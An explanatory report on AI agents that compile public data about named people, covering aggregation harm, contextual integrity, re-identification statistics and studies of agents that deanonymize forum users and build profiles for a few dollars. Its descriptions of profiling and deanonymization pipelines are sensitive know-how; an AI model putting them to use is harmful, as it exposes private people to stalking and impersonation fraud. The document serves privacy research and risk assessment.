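# AI agents that compile public data about a person, and the risk of impersonation

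## What is an aggregation harm, and what would an impersonation kit contain?

An AI agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and uses other tools over many steps to finish a task. When people ask an agent to research a particular person, it usually produces a profile, an organised collection of facts about that person from several sources. Most profiles serve ordinary purposes, such as an employer checking an applicant or a tenant looking up a landlord. But a profile also contains much of what an impostor needs. With samples of the person's voice, face or writing added, it may be enough to let someone pass as that person, in which case it is an impersonation kit.

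Impostors researched people long before language models existed, and they now have better tools for impersonating them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) summarises an FBI alert about impostors who pose as White House officials, Cabinet members and members of Congress, with cases going back to 2023. They send AI-generated voice messages and texts to targets who include the officials' relatives and acquaintances. Senior officials have always been easy to research, but the newer worry is that an agent can research a private citizen in minutes.

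An aggregation harm is harm that arises from combining pieces of information, none of which would cause it alone. This makes policy difficult, because a developer who judges each page an agent opens will rarely find a dangerous one.

### What an agent does when someone asks about a person

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes an early commercial agent of this sort. It searches, reads large amounts of text, images and documents, and changes course in response to new information. When it researches a person, much of what it finds comes from these changes of course, because each fact leads to the next.

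In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent to audit how exposed people are, and gave it only a full name and an affiliation. In each round, the agent searches, discards results that seem to be about someone else, extracts facts from the rest and reconciles them with what it already has, correcting or deleting facts where sources conflict. It then reasons over the whole collection to draw conclusions and identify what is missing, and the next round starts from there.

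They sort the results into three tiers. The first holds explicit facts, such as an email address. The second holds facts that a single text implies. For example, a blog post complaining about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work suggests that the writer is in Melbourne. The third holds conclusions that no single source contains. In their example, a researcher posts under a pseudonym about a first paper at a named conference, with the identifying details masked, and on another day mentions food near campus. The platform displays the user's city, and the conference publishes its list of accepted papers. Combining these details reveals the researcher's name. This is re-identification, which means linking anonymous or pseudonymous data to a particular person.

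The subject is the person whose data the agent compiles, the requester is whoever asks for it, and the recipient is the person or institution that an impostor later tries to deceive. The requester may be the impostor, or may be innocent and pass the profile on. The recipient plays no part in the exchange with the agent. This is a problem for developers, who can see the request but not the phone call that might result from it.

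Maya Lind, an invented example, is the treasurer of a swimming club. Many details about her are public, though nobody has been careless. The club's staff page shows her name, photograph and role. Race results list her age group and the meets she has swum in. She talks for a few minutes about the club's new pool in a podcast clip, and she has written product reviews under her first name and an initial. A relative's public wedding post includes her in the family photographs and names her sister.

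### The parts of a kit

An impersonation kit has five kinds of content, and they do different jobs.

| Part | What it is for | Maya Lind's public traces |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying facts | Fixing which person is meant; answering routine identity checks | Staff page, age group in race results |
| Relationships and routines | Knowing who trusts the subject, and what she would normally ask of them | Wedding post, her role at the club, past meets |
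| Samples of voice and face | Making the recipient recognise her | Podcast clip, photographs |
| Samples of writing | Making a message read like one of hers | Product reviews |
| Present circumstances | Giving a reason for getting in touch now | A coming meet, the new pool |

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), which models fraud that uses generated media, gives a similar list of what impostors gather: voice samples, video footage, examples of how the person communicates, and a map of the person's relationships.

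Voice gets the most attention because cloning it takes so little material. A few seconds of speech are enough for a convincing voice clone (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice), according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), a study of robots and virtual characters, distinguishes two possible effects of a familiar voice. It can trigger recognition and bring to mind what the listener knows and feels about the speaker. A separate, stronger effect would be for listeners to judge the artificial speaker across many traits as they would judge the original. Applied to fraud, the distinction means that a clone of Maya's voice may make her sister think of Maya, but it does not supply anything Maya would say. The facts in the profile have to supply that, which is presumably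 why *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from synthetic voices, lists the combination of personal data with a synthetic voice as a separate risk.

Imitating someone in writing similarly involves two separate tasks, sounding like the person and expressing their views, which draw on different data. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI clones of specific individuals, describes earlier work in which further training on a person's messages captured everyday chat style better, while methods that look up stored material about the person did better on opinions and preferences. Public figures leave a lot of text, as *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) points out, but ordinary people leave less. Maya has a handful of reviews, and a review of swimming goggles is a poor guide to how she writes to a colleague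 about an overdue invoice.

Details about a person's present circumstances go out of date fastest. Unlike a birth date, which stays useful for life, news of next weekend's meet is worthless within two weeks. These details matter because an impostor needs a pretext for making contact. The impostors in the FBI's alert chatted about current events and American policy, or proposed a meeting, and they also asked for personal documents or a wire transfer.

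### Finding the person and passing as the person

Compiling a profile of a person and imitating that person are separate tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. A profile is good when its facts are true and belong to the right person, and it typically fails by merging two people, such as two Maya Linds. Researchers can score it by checking each fact, as Chen and colleagues did. That method can't measure imitation, which succeeds when somebody believes it. An agent might compile a flawless profile of a man who has never been recorded, and so have no sample of his voice to clone. A person with thirty seconds of a stranger's voice can clone it without knowing the stranger's name.

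Whether an impersonation is convincing therefore depends on who must be convinced, over what channel, and for how long. Suppose an impostor posing as Maya wants money from the swimming club. A volunteer bookkeeper who has met her twice would be fairly easy to convince with one email, in roughly her manner, about a deposit for the new pool. Her sister would be much harder to convince in a ten-minute phone call, because she can ask about anything. A bank clerk has never heard Maya's voice, so a voice clone wouldn't help, and the impostor would need her birth date and account details.

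The choice of channel can make an impersonation more convincing. If an impostor breaks into Maya's real email account and writes from it, the message passes the technical checks on the sender. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that matching the sender's style then removes some of the oddities that would otherwise alert the reader. Impostors can also build trust over time. In May 2025, the FBI warned of a campaign in which impostors used texts and AI-generated voice messages to build rapport with current and former officials and their contacts before trying to get into their personal accounts. Recorded messages have an advantage over live calls because the recipient can't interrupt with a question.

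*Synthetic Trust Attacks* points out that a fake only has to be plausible to someone under emotional pressure and short of time. It cites an accuracy of about 55.5% for people detecting fakes, compared with 50% for guessing. So a claim that some number of seconds of audio is "enough to impersonate anyone" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the recipient, the channel and the duration.

### Aggregation as a harm of its own

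An aggregation harm is an injury caused by combining pieces of information that do no harm separately. The standard account in privacy law is *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), by Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University. The paper maps the problems people use the word "privacy" for, rather than seeking a single definition. It identifies sixteen problems in four groups: collecting information, processing it, disseminating it, and invading someone's private life directly. Aggregation is a form of processing, so it can cause harm after the collecting is over and before anyone has disclosed anything.

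He reasons that people have some idea of what a piece of information reveals when they give it out, but that combining it with other pieces can reveal facts they did not expect anyone to learn. Maya agreed to a photograph on the staff page and to a podcast, and could judge what each would reveal, but nobody asked her about combining them. Courts have a related idea, mosaic theory, under which a collection of information can deserve protection even if its individual pieces do not.

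Solove distinguishes aggregation from identification, which is linking data to a living individual. In his illustration, quoted in Open Rights Group's summary of his article, *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a database may hold a huge amount about a woman but rarely affect her daily life, while in a world of checkpoints officials would constantly identify her but know little else about her. An agent that looks up a named person both aggregates and identifies. An impostor then adds what Solove calls appropriation, the use of someone's identity for another person's ends. However, his taxonomy covers only harms to the person the data describes. In an impersonation, a bookkeeper who pays a false invoice is also a victim, and the profile may never have included her data.

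*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. It calls a privacy harm "compositional" when three conditions hold: each step is lawful by itself; each step is necessary, so that removing any one would have prevented the harm; and the chain as a whole carries information out of the setting where someone shared it, against that setting's norms, with a real effect on the person. Someone who reviews only one step will therefore rightly find nothing wrong with it.

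Impersonation fits this definition imperfectly. The full chain fails the condition of lawfulness because the fraud at the end is a crime, though the earlier steps, which an agent handles, may all be lawful. The condition of necessity fits worse, because an impostor can still telephone without Maya's product reviews. Aggregation harms in this field often rely on redundant information, so deleting one item may protect the subject very little.

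*A Feeling of Unease About Privacy Law*, Ann Bartow's reply to Solove's 2006 article, objects that his taxonomy does not present the harms of privacy invasions compellingly enough. That objection is much weaker here, because a forged payment request costs somebody money. María Angel and Ryan Calo object instead that a concept with no clear boundary cannot tell courts or legislators what counts as a privacy problem. In *Against Privacy Essentialism*, Solove (2026) answers that narrow definitions do more damage, because courts that equate privacy with secrecy never get as far as weighing the harm. He is persuasive about the courts, but Angel and Calo's objection still matters for anyone writing a rule for agents, since biographies and family trees also aggregate information about people. Solove himself says that none of the activities in his taxonomy is inherently bad, so identifying an activity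 as aggregation still leaves its harm to be weighed.

### Why "it was already public" does not settle the matter

Helen Nissenbaum's *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998) challenges the most common defence of profiling, that the information was already public. It describes a man going about his day in public. One person notices his clothes, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth watches him march for gay and lesbian rights. No single observation threatens him. People in public could count on being, in Nissenbaum's phrase, "seen by hundreds, noticed by none". Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. It depended on the limits of memory and the difficulty of searching, and computers removed it without anyone deciding that they should.

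Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, brought to legal scholarship her theory that privacy means the appropriate flow of information. People constantly and willingly share information, but the setting shapes where they expect it to go. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness, for example, does not expect the doctor to tell the patient's employer. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) specifies a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. To test a new practice, one compares all five before and after it is introduced.

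The wedding post is an example. A relative shared it to tell friends and family who was there, as part of a celebration. An agent later tells a stranger, on demand, who Maya's sister is, and neither sister knows. The subject and the fact are the same, which is all that "already public" describes, but the sender, the receiver and the terms have changed.

The word "public" also has several meanings, and Solove and Woodrow Hartzog separate three of them in *The Great Scrape* (2025). It can describe how widely something is known or accessible, it can be an official designation, as with public records, or it can mean "not private". Arguing that information isn't private because it is "public" in the last sense is circular. Information officially designated as public can still put people in danger. Nissenbaum recalls the murder of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, whose killer had traced her through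 drivers' records. The outcry led to a federal law restricting the sale of such records.

Contextual integrity has its own weaknesses. Nissenbaum recognized from the start that if the norms are mere convention, people will get used to profiling and the objection will lapse. She replies that at least some norms must protect something of independent value. For the information flows that feed a kit, that value could plausibly be protection against impostors. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, doubts that judges could apply the theory predictably and expects well-funded companies to win arguments about which setting is relevant. Agents make the theory harder to apply because they work across many settings within a single task. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports disagreement over whether the theory needs a supplement, a revision or a replacement.

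Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate how invasive it would be for a stranger to have each tier of information in their scheme. People rated deeper tiers as more invasive, and conclusions drawn across several sources as the most invasive. The same people disagreed about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all, with answers ranging from no invasion to a severe one.

The theory allows for that split. A flow of information that breaks the norms of its setting is suspect, but it can still be justified if it serves the purposes of that setting or some wider value. A club member might type the same request as the impostor to check whether the new treasurer has a conviction for fraud. He would also be moving information from one setting to another, but most members would be grateful.

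## How few facts are enough to single out one person?

Impostors and agents sometimes start without a person's full name. Maya Lind signs her product reviews with only her first name and an initial, so an impostor can't use them until somebody works out which Maya wrote them. The difficulty depends on how much each known fact reduces the number of possible writers. Information theory measures that reduction in bits.

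### Counting in bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among 330 million, roughly the population of the United States, takes about log₂(330,000,000) ≈ 28.3 bits. For the whole world, it takes 33 bits, as Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) point out in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*.

A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of the population supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits. Sex supplies about 1 bit. A birth date supplies up to 14.8, since a life of 78 years contains 28,470 dates. A five-digit ZIP code, the American postcode, supplies up to about 15, since there are about 33,000 of them. Bits from independent facts add up, so the three together supply at most 30.8, more than the 28.3 needed. Researchers use the term quasi-identifiers for such facts, which don't identify a person alone but help to do so in combination.

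The actual number of bits is lower, because a fact supplies its maximum only if all its values are equally common. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook calculates 29.7 bits for the same three facts. Even that figure assumes the facts are independent, but sex and age are not, since women live longer. Having more bits than the population requires also doesn't guarantee that everyone's combination is unique. The three facts allow about 1.9 billion combinations, but if 330 million people were assigned combinations at random, only about 84% would have one to themselves.

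This falls further in crowded ZIP codes. *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (Cook, 2018) uses 9,330 as the average population of a ZIP code. That makes about 60 women for each year of birth, and about 85% of them would have a birth date that no other woman in the group shared. In a ZIP code five times as populous, there would be about 300 women for each year, and only 44% would have a unique birth date. College towns are the extreme case. According to *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006), a 19-year-old woman in one ZIP code of College Station, Texas, shared her age, sex and ZIP code with 3,744 others. Even her full birth date would leave about ten candidates.

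### From census tables to film ratings

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that a few facts can identify people even in data without names. As she recounts in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), she bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Many states were releasing hospital records that left out names and addresses but kept the other three details. Matching those details across the two sources can link names to diagnoses, and Sweeney used this method to find the medical record of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts.

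She used 1990 census data to estimate how many people were exposed. The combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. The figure fell to 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and to 18% with the county.

Golle repeated the analysis on the 2000 census and got 63%. For 1990 he got 61%, and he could not explain with certainty why this differed from Sweeney's figure. Her counting rule probably accounts for much of the difference. She counted everyone in an age group in a ZIP code as unique if the group had no more people than there were possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24 there are 4,380 combinations, so a group of 4,380 people would all count as unique. If their birthdays fell at random, only about 37% of them would be. Even if Americans were spread evenly across ZIP codes, enough people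 would share a birth date and sex with someone in their ZIP code by chance to limit the national figure to about 86%, based on Sweeney's own counts of ZIP codes and dates. Golle estimated these chance matches directly, so his 63% is the better number to cite.

Film ratings can also single out a person. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an attacker would have to know about a subscriber to find that person's record, which takes about 19 bits of information. Their method scores every record against the known ratings, gives rarely rated films more weight, and accepts the best match only if it scores well above the second best. Eight ratings with dates singled out 99% of records, even when two of the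 ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%.

This works because tastes vary so much that almost no subscriber's ratings closely resemble another's. Knowing one film that a person rated does little to identify them, but few people have rated the same eight. Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared a few dozen public profiles on the film site IMDb with the Netflix data and found very strong matches for two of them. They had no way to confirm the matches and called the exercise a proof of concept.

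Movements are similarly distinctive. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving the nearest antenna and the hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. The figure varies with the population. In Shenzhen, four points singled out nearly 75% of phone users, and further points raised this only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

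The highest figure comes from *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019), which estimates that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. The estimate is based on a statistical model of the Massachusetts population, and nobody re-identified those people. The model learns from a sample how common each value is and which values go together. If a random person has a given set of attributes with probability *p*, the chance that nobody else among *n* people shares it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Each added attribute lowers *p*, so this chance quickly approaches 1.

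### Hiding in a group

One response to matches like Sweeney's is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it fits at least *k* records. The data holder usually achieves this by making facts coarser, such as by giving a year of birth instead of a full date. This helps a great deal against an attacker who has only census-style facts. Golle found that sex, ZIP code and year of birth single out only 0.2% of Americans, and that the median person under 50 is in a group of about 200 people who share all three.

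The protection fails when the attacker knows something else. Suppose Maya's physiotherapy clinic releases records with *k* set to five, and five of them fit a woman of her age in her area. If all five have the same diagnosis, an attacker learns hers without knowing which record is hers. If the diagnoses differ, the attacker needs only 2.3 more bits of information to single out her record. The swimming club's race results show that Maya missed the spring meets, and only one of the five patients had treatment that spring. The clinic had no reason to treat appointment dates as a quasi-identifier, because it didn't know about the race results.

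The data holder has to decide in advance which facts an attacker might have. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that this is impossible for data such as film ratings or purchases, where any entry might be known to somebody. Making thousands of columns less precise until every record matches at least one other would also leave little worth publishing.

### Unique is not yet identified

Most of the percentages above count unique records, and a unique record still has no name on it. Defenders of de-identified data, including the law professor Jane Yakowitz, the health-data researcher Khaled El Emam and the former Ontario privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian, have raised this objection for years.

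A released dataset usually covers a small part of the population, so a record that is unique in it may also match people outside it. Rocher and colleagues give the example of an insurer that publishes records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee, but the employee might be among the 99,000 customers left out, and the record might belong to someone else. An attacker also needs a second source that contains names and covers the right people. *Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets* therefore uses a stricter measure, counting only the records that an attacker could match with certainty against the whole population.

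Attempts to name real people succeed less often than the uniqueness figures suggest. Sweeney's team tried to identify volunteers who had put their DNA data online, as Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*. Of the 579 who gave their ZIP code, birth date and sex, the team named 241, or 42%. Allowing for nicknames, 97% of those names were correct, so the shortfall came from people for whom the team found no name. Matching public photographs of faces to genomes has a low average success rate in practice, according to *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images*. Even in the well-known Weld case, Rocher and colleagues estimate that Sweeney's three facts gave her only a 77% chance of having the right man.

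They reply that an attacker can make the same calculation and see which matches to trust. When their model rated an American record as more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time. More facts also reduce the doubt quickly. If Weld's record had listed his five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

El Emam also argued that larger datasets contain more people who resemble each other, and he estimated that four location points would single out only 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this on the phone records of a million people. El Emam's method assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one double, and they prove that this always gives the lowest possible estimate. Starting from a sample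 of 200,000 people with two points each, it predicts that 30% of the full million would be unique, when the true figure is about 70%. Their own model estimates that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people, with a guaranteed minimum of 22%.

That answers the objection about the 1%, but it too measures uniqueness, and the critics are still right that an attacker needs a source of names. Narayanan and Shmatikov would put the burden on whoever holds the data to prove that nobody can link it to individuals. The critics' point applies most to an attacker with a single list to compare. An agent can search the web for a name and check a doubtful match by searching again.

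### Identifying people from ordinary writing

For decades, pseudonymous forum accounts had further protection because the older methods needed data in columns, while forum posts are text that a skilled investigator would have to read. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models remove that protection in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They report precision, the share of the answers given that are right, and recall, the share of findable people whom the method correctly finds. The method can trade recall for precision by declining to answer.

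In their first test, an agent with access to the open web tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn pages in their forum profiles. A language model first summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. On Reddit, the agent correctly named 13 of 25 people who posted about academic life, but only 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice, because many of those wrote about software work in general terms.

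These people had all revealed their names somewhere. Only one test involved people who had a real expectation of anonymity. It used interviews with scientists that the AI developer Anthropic had partly redacted and then published. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, but this number is uncertain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

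An open-web test cannot separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, so Lermen and colleagues also ran tests with fixed lists of candidates. In these tests, a language model extracted identifying details from each account, such as a profession, a city or a hobby. A search then shortlisted the candidates whose details were closest in meaning to the target's. A model compared the shortlist with the target, picked the most likely candidate and verified the match. The system used a confidence score to decide whether to answer or abstain. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix method to each dataset.

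| Task | Candidates | Recall of older method at 99% precision | Recall with language models at 99% precision | Recall with language models at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn page to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Match a user's posts in one Reddit film forum to posts in others | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Match a user's earlier Reddit comments to later ones | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

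Most of the gain in the LinkedIn test came from the comparison and verification. Without them, recall at 99% precision was 4.4%. The film test gave the weakest results. It is the closest to the Netflix study, because both methods used only opinions about films. Nearly half of those users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for people with one film in common to 48.1% for people with ten or more, which is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic of bits.

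A larger pool of candidates makes the task harder, but only gradually. At 90% precision, recall in the LinkedIn test fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Every tenfold increase adds 3.3 bits to the information needed to identify someone, and it lowered recall by about nine percentage points. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, though 100 million is about a thousand times the largest pool tested.

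In most of these tests, the right person was always among the candidates, but a real attacker often searches for someone who isn't there. Suppose only one account in 10,000 has a match. A method that wrongly names someone for one in every thousand unmatched accounts would then produce about ten false names for each person it could find. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method would still find at least 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision. I would not rely on that figure, because it requires a false-match rate of around one in a million, and the test included only 5,000 unmatched accounts, too few to measure a rate that low.

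Researchers can check these results only if they know who the people really are, which they can arrange in two ways. One is to take accounts that name their owners and delete the identifying details, as in the Hacker News tests. But people who link their accounts to their real names were not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The other way is to split one person's history in two and try to match the halves. For the comparison over time, Lermen and colleagues left a one-year gap between the halves so that shared news events would not reveal the match. Even so, two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's public and secret accounts.

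Both choices inflate recall, so the percentages are a poor guide to the risk for a careful person. The comparison with older methods is much more reliable, because the models and the older methods were tested on the same data. The models date from late 2025, and giving them more time to reason improved the results, so newer models would probably do better.

All these methods produce a name or a link between two accounts. The extraction step reduces hundreds of comments to a list of traits, so it loses the person's phrasing, which is much of what an imitator would want. An impostor with a successful match would know that Maya Lind wrote the goggles review, but none of these studies tested whether anyone could then write an email that her bookkeeper would believe.

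## What can an AI agent find out about a named person, and at what cost?

An agent given a person's name can skip re-identification and start collecting data. How much it learns depends on how well it can find text about the person and how much it can infer from that text. Researchers tested inference first, before language models could search for themselves.

### From reading posts to finding them

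In 2023, people still had to supply the text for a model to analyze. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. The example of the hook turn in Melbourne comes from this study. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most accurate, with a correct first guess 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy was highest for sex (98%) and lowest for income (63%). The researchers estimated that it cost a hundredth as much as a human reader and worked 240 times as fast.

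After a commercial tool had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%, because slang and local customs remained in the text.

The study counted the model's answer as right when it matched what the researchers had inferred from the same comments. Nobody checked the answers with the Reddit users. The study therefore shows that a model can do a careful reader's work cheaply, but it could not have shown that a model can infer things such a reader would miss.

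AI agents with web tools can collect personal data without a user supplying the text that contains it. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, had agents collect the names, email addresses, phone numbers, office addresses and web pages of computer science professors at ten leading universities. The agents started with only the university's name. They found up to 536 items, with up to 95.9% precision, and did better than the same models without web tools. A typical task took a GPT-4o agent about ten seconds and cost two cents.

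The scoring was generous because, for everything except the names, the researchers asked each question five times and counted a success if any answer matched what was online. An impostor who got five conflicting phone numbers would have to try them to find the right one. Professors' contact details are also among the easiest personal facts to find, since universities publish them so that strangers can get in touch.

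### Thirty researchers, starting from a name and an affiliation

Chen and colleagues went much further in their test, where their agent looked for facts in all three of their tiers, from explicit facts to conclusions drawn across several sources. They recruited 30 people who were first author on papers at a recent computer science conference, all of whom consented, and gave the agent each person's name and main affiliation. Annotators checked every fact by hand. For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to commercial products and to three computer science doctoral students, whom they call human experts.

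| Method | Facts per person | Accuracy of facts | Seconds per person | Runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 810 | 3% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 1,257 | 3% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 315 | 30% |
| Custom agent with Qwen3 Coder | 19.2 | 78% | 120 | 17% |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning, as sold | 9.2 | 92% | 278 | 0% |
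| Doctoral students | 15.4 | 100% | 1,094 | not applicable |

GPT-4.1 produced the longest profiles, but about 21 of its 101 facts were wrong, compared with about 7 of 96 for Google's Gemini, so Gemini found more true facts. GPT-4.1 did worst on personality and values, where a fifth of its facts were correct, and it got about half right on skills and career history. Gemini was weakest on basic identity (name, ethnicity, sex and age), where 59% of its facts were correct. An impostor who doesn't know which facts are false may be exposed by repeating one to someone close to the subject.

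According to the paper's abstract, an agent can achieve accuracy above 90% within ten minutes for under three dollars. In this test, only the GPT-4o agent was both that accurate and that fast, at just over five minutes. The Gemini agent took 21 minutes, longer than the students, and the three-dollar figure comes from the Gemini runs. The speed claim better fits a second test, on volunteers, in which the agent averaged six minutes.

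### Do agents beat human investigators?

The Gemini agent recorded an average of 96 facts per subject and the students recorded 15, but this ratio overstates the agent's advantage. The students used an average of 14.6 web pages per subject and recorded about one fact from each. The agent used 12.8 pages and recorded seven or eight facts from each. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from how finely they divided what they read into separate facts. A student told to record every separate fact on those pages would have produced a much longer list.

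Lin, Pi and colleagues got the opposite result in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, where the human analyst had no time limit. Their agent, which ran on Qwen models in February 2026, started with only the names of ten people who had agreed to take part. The analyst researched the same people and decided when each profile was complete.

The analyst took 4.2 hours per person and the agent took 1.5. The analyst was correct in 95% of claims, compared with 81% for the agent, and covered 93% of the facts on the answer key, compared with 73%. This comparison is biased towards the analyst, because the answer key was based on the analyst's findings, which the subjects then corrected. Even so, a careful person with half a day probably still produced a better profile than an agent in early 2026.

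The same study also tested which part of the agent's work mattered most. Without the clean-up stage, which merged duplicate entries and settled contradictions, accuracy fell from 81% to 67%, and the share of fields with contradictory values rose from 18% to 42%. Coverage fell only from 73% to 70%, since the agent could still find the pages. The harder part was working out which pages described the same person and which were out of date, a task that used to take an investigator hours.

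### What became cheap

*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) reports the lowest price for a whole profile, at 14 to 18 cents. Its system read the LinkedIn and Facebook pages of 14 cybersecurity professionals and built each profile in about eight and a half minutes. It cost less than Chen and colleagues' agent, largely because it read two sites instead of searching the whole web.

Suppose Maya Lind's swimming club has 200 members. Profiling all of them would cost about $32 at the lower price and at most $600 at the higher one. At these prices, an impostor could profile the whole club and then pick whoever looked easiest to imitate, whereas an investigator who charges by the hour has to be told whom to investigate. The profiling could also be fast, because many copies of an agent can run at once. Lermen and colleagues report that their agent re-identified people in minutes, where a human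 investigator would need hours.

The skill required had fallen much less, at least with the products on sale in 2025. The best of them, GPT-4o with search and reasoning, returned nine facts per person. Most of the others mainly returned errors. Meta AI's research mode produced 18 claims per person, of which fewer than 1% were correct, and for Gemini's ordinary search mode the share was 4%. The strongest results all came from agents that computer scientists had built for the purpose. The gap between those agents and commercial products has probably narrowed since then, because general-purpose agents now do much of the repeated searching and checking that the researchers had to program themselves.

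Agents can also combine inferences across sources, a change that a price comparison doesn't show. In 2023, a model could infer that a commenter lived in Melbourne, but only from comments somebody had given it. An agent can use that inference to search for the person in Melbourne. One volunteer in the study by Chen and colleagues had a public account about hobbies. The person tagged cafés near work in one city on weekdays and places in another city at weekends, and regularly posted from expensive restaurants. From these posts, the agent worked out the weekly commute, the location of the family home and a likely income bracket. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, since no single post had revealed any of these things.

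### People who are not academics

Computer scientists have unusually rich public records, including publication lists, staff pages and often a personal website. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because this made them a worst case that annotators could also check. The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-4.1 on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked their own profiles. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. It was less accurate with photographs, 60% of which showed the right person.

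GPT-4.1 scored 92% here but 79% on the academics, which is odd because academics' records should be easier to check. The paper does not explain the difference, but the volunteers may have accepted descriptions of their personality that the annotators had rejected as unsupported. The volunteers were also not a cross-section of the public. The paper says that half of its main participants were scholars, and it treats the results as a likely upper bound.

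*Social-HUMINT* reports still higher figures. Of the facts its system extracted, 97.9% were correct, and the system found 96.6% of the facts it should have found. Participants rated its inferences about them, such as their tone and career direction, at 4.73 out of 5. The 96.6% and the 4.73 deserve some caution. Participants had to notice which facts were missing, so anything they had forgotten posting would not have counted as a miss. The paper calls 96.6% a lower bound for this reason, but forgotten posts would make the figure too high. The ratings covered inferences that are easy to agree with, such as that a participant's communication style is professional.

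In a harder test from the same study, each participant ranked four options in each of twelve scenarios, and the system tried to predict the ranking from the person's profile. It picked the person's first choice 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best on questions about how people communicate and worst on questions about their interests. Nobody tried to deceive the participants, so the result doesn't show whether a deception based on the profile would work.

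Participants needed active public profiles on both sites. Lin and colleagues also tested mainly people with many academic or professional pages, and they warn that the results may not apply to people with a thin or scattered record. Agents may find fewer facts about such people and also make more mistakes. *mimeo* (2026), which describes a toolkit that turns experts' public material into profiles for AI agents, reports a more serious identity failure for the least visible person in its collection. It also warns that a profile may preserve an opinion the person has since abandoned. An agent looking for Maya would find little about her, and it might fill the gaps with facts about another Maya Lind.

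All these tests used models that are now old. Kim and colleagues used models from mid-2024, and Chen and colleagues mostly used models from the first half of 2025. Although *Social-HUMINT* appeared in October 2026, the newest model it tested dates from August 2025. The models in use in December 2026 would probably find more and make fewer mistakes about the same people. Refusal rates are harder to predict, because they depend on what developers decide to allow.

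### What agents find and what people mind

The agent most often found facts about the researchers' accomplishments and online presence. A large share of these came from university and academic sites, followed by LinkedIn, the programming site GitHub and social media. Among the volunteers, 75% discovered information published without their consent, and all of them said they had no control over the sources.

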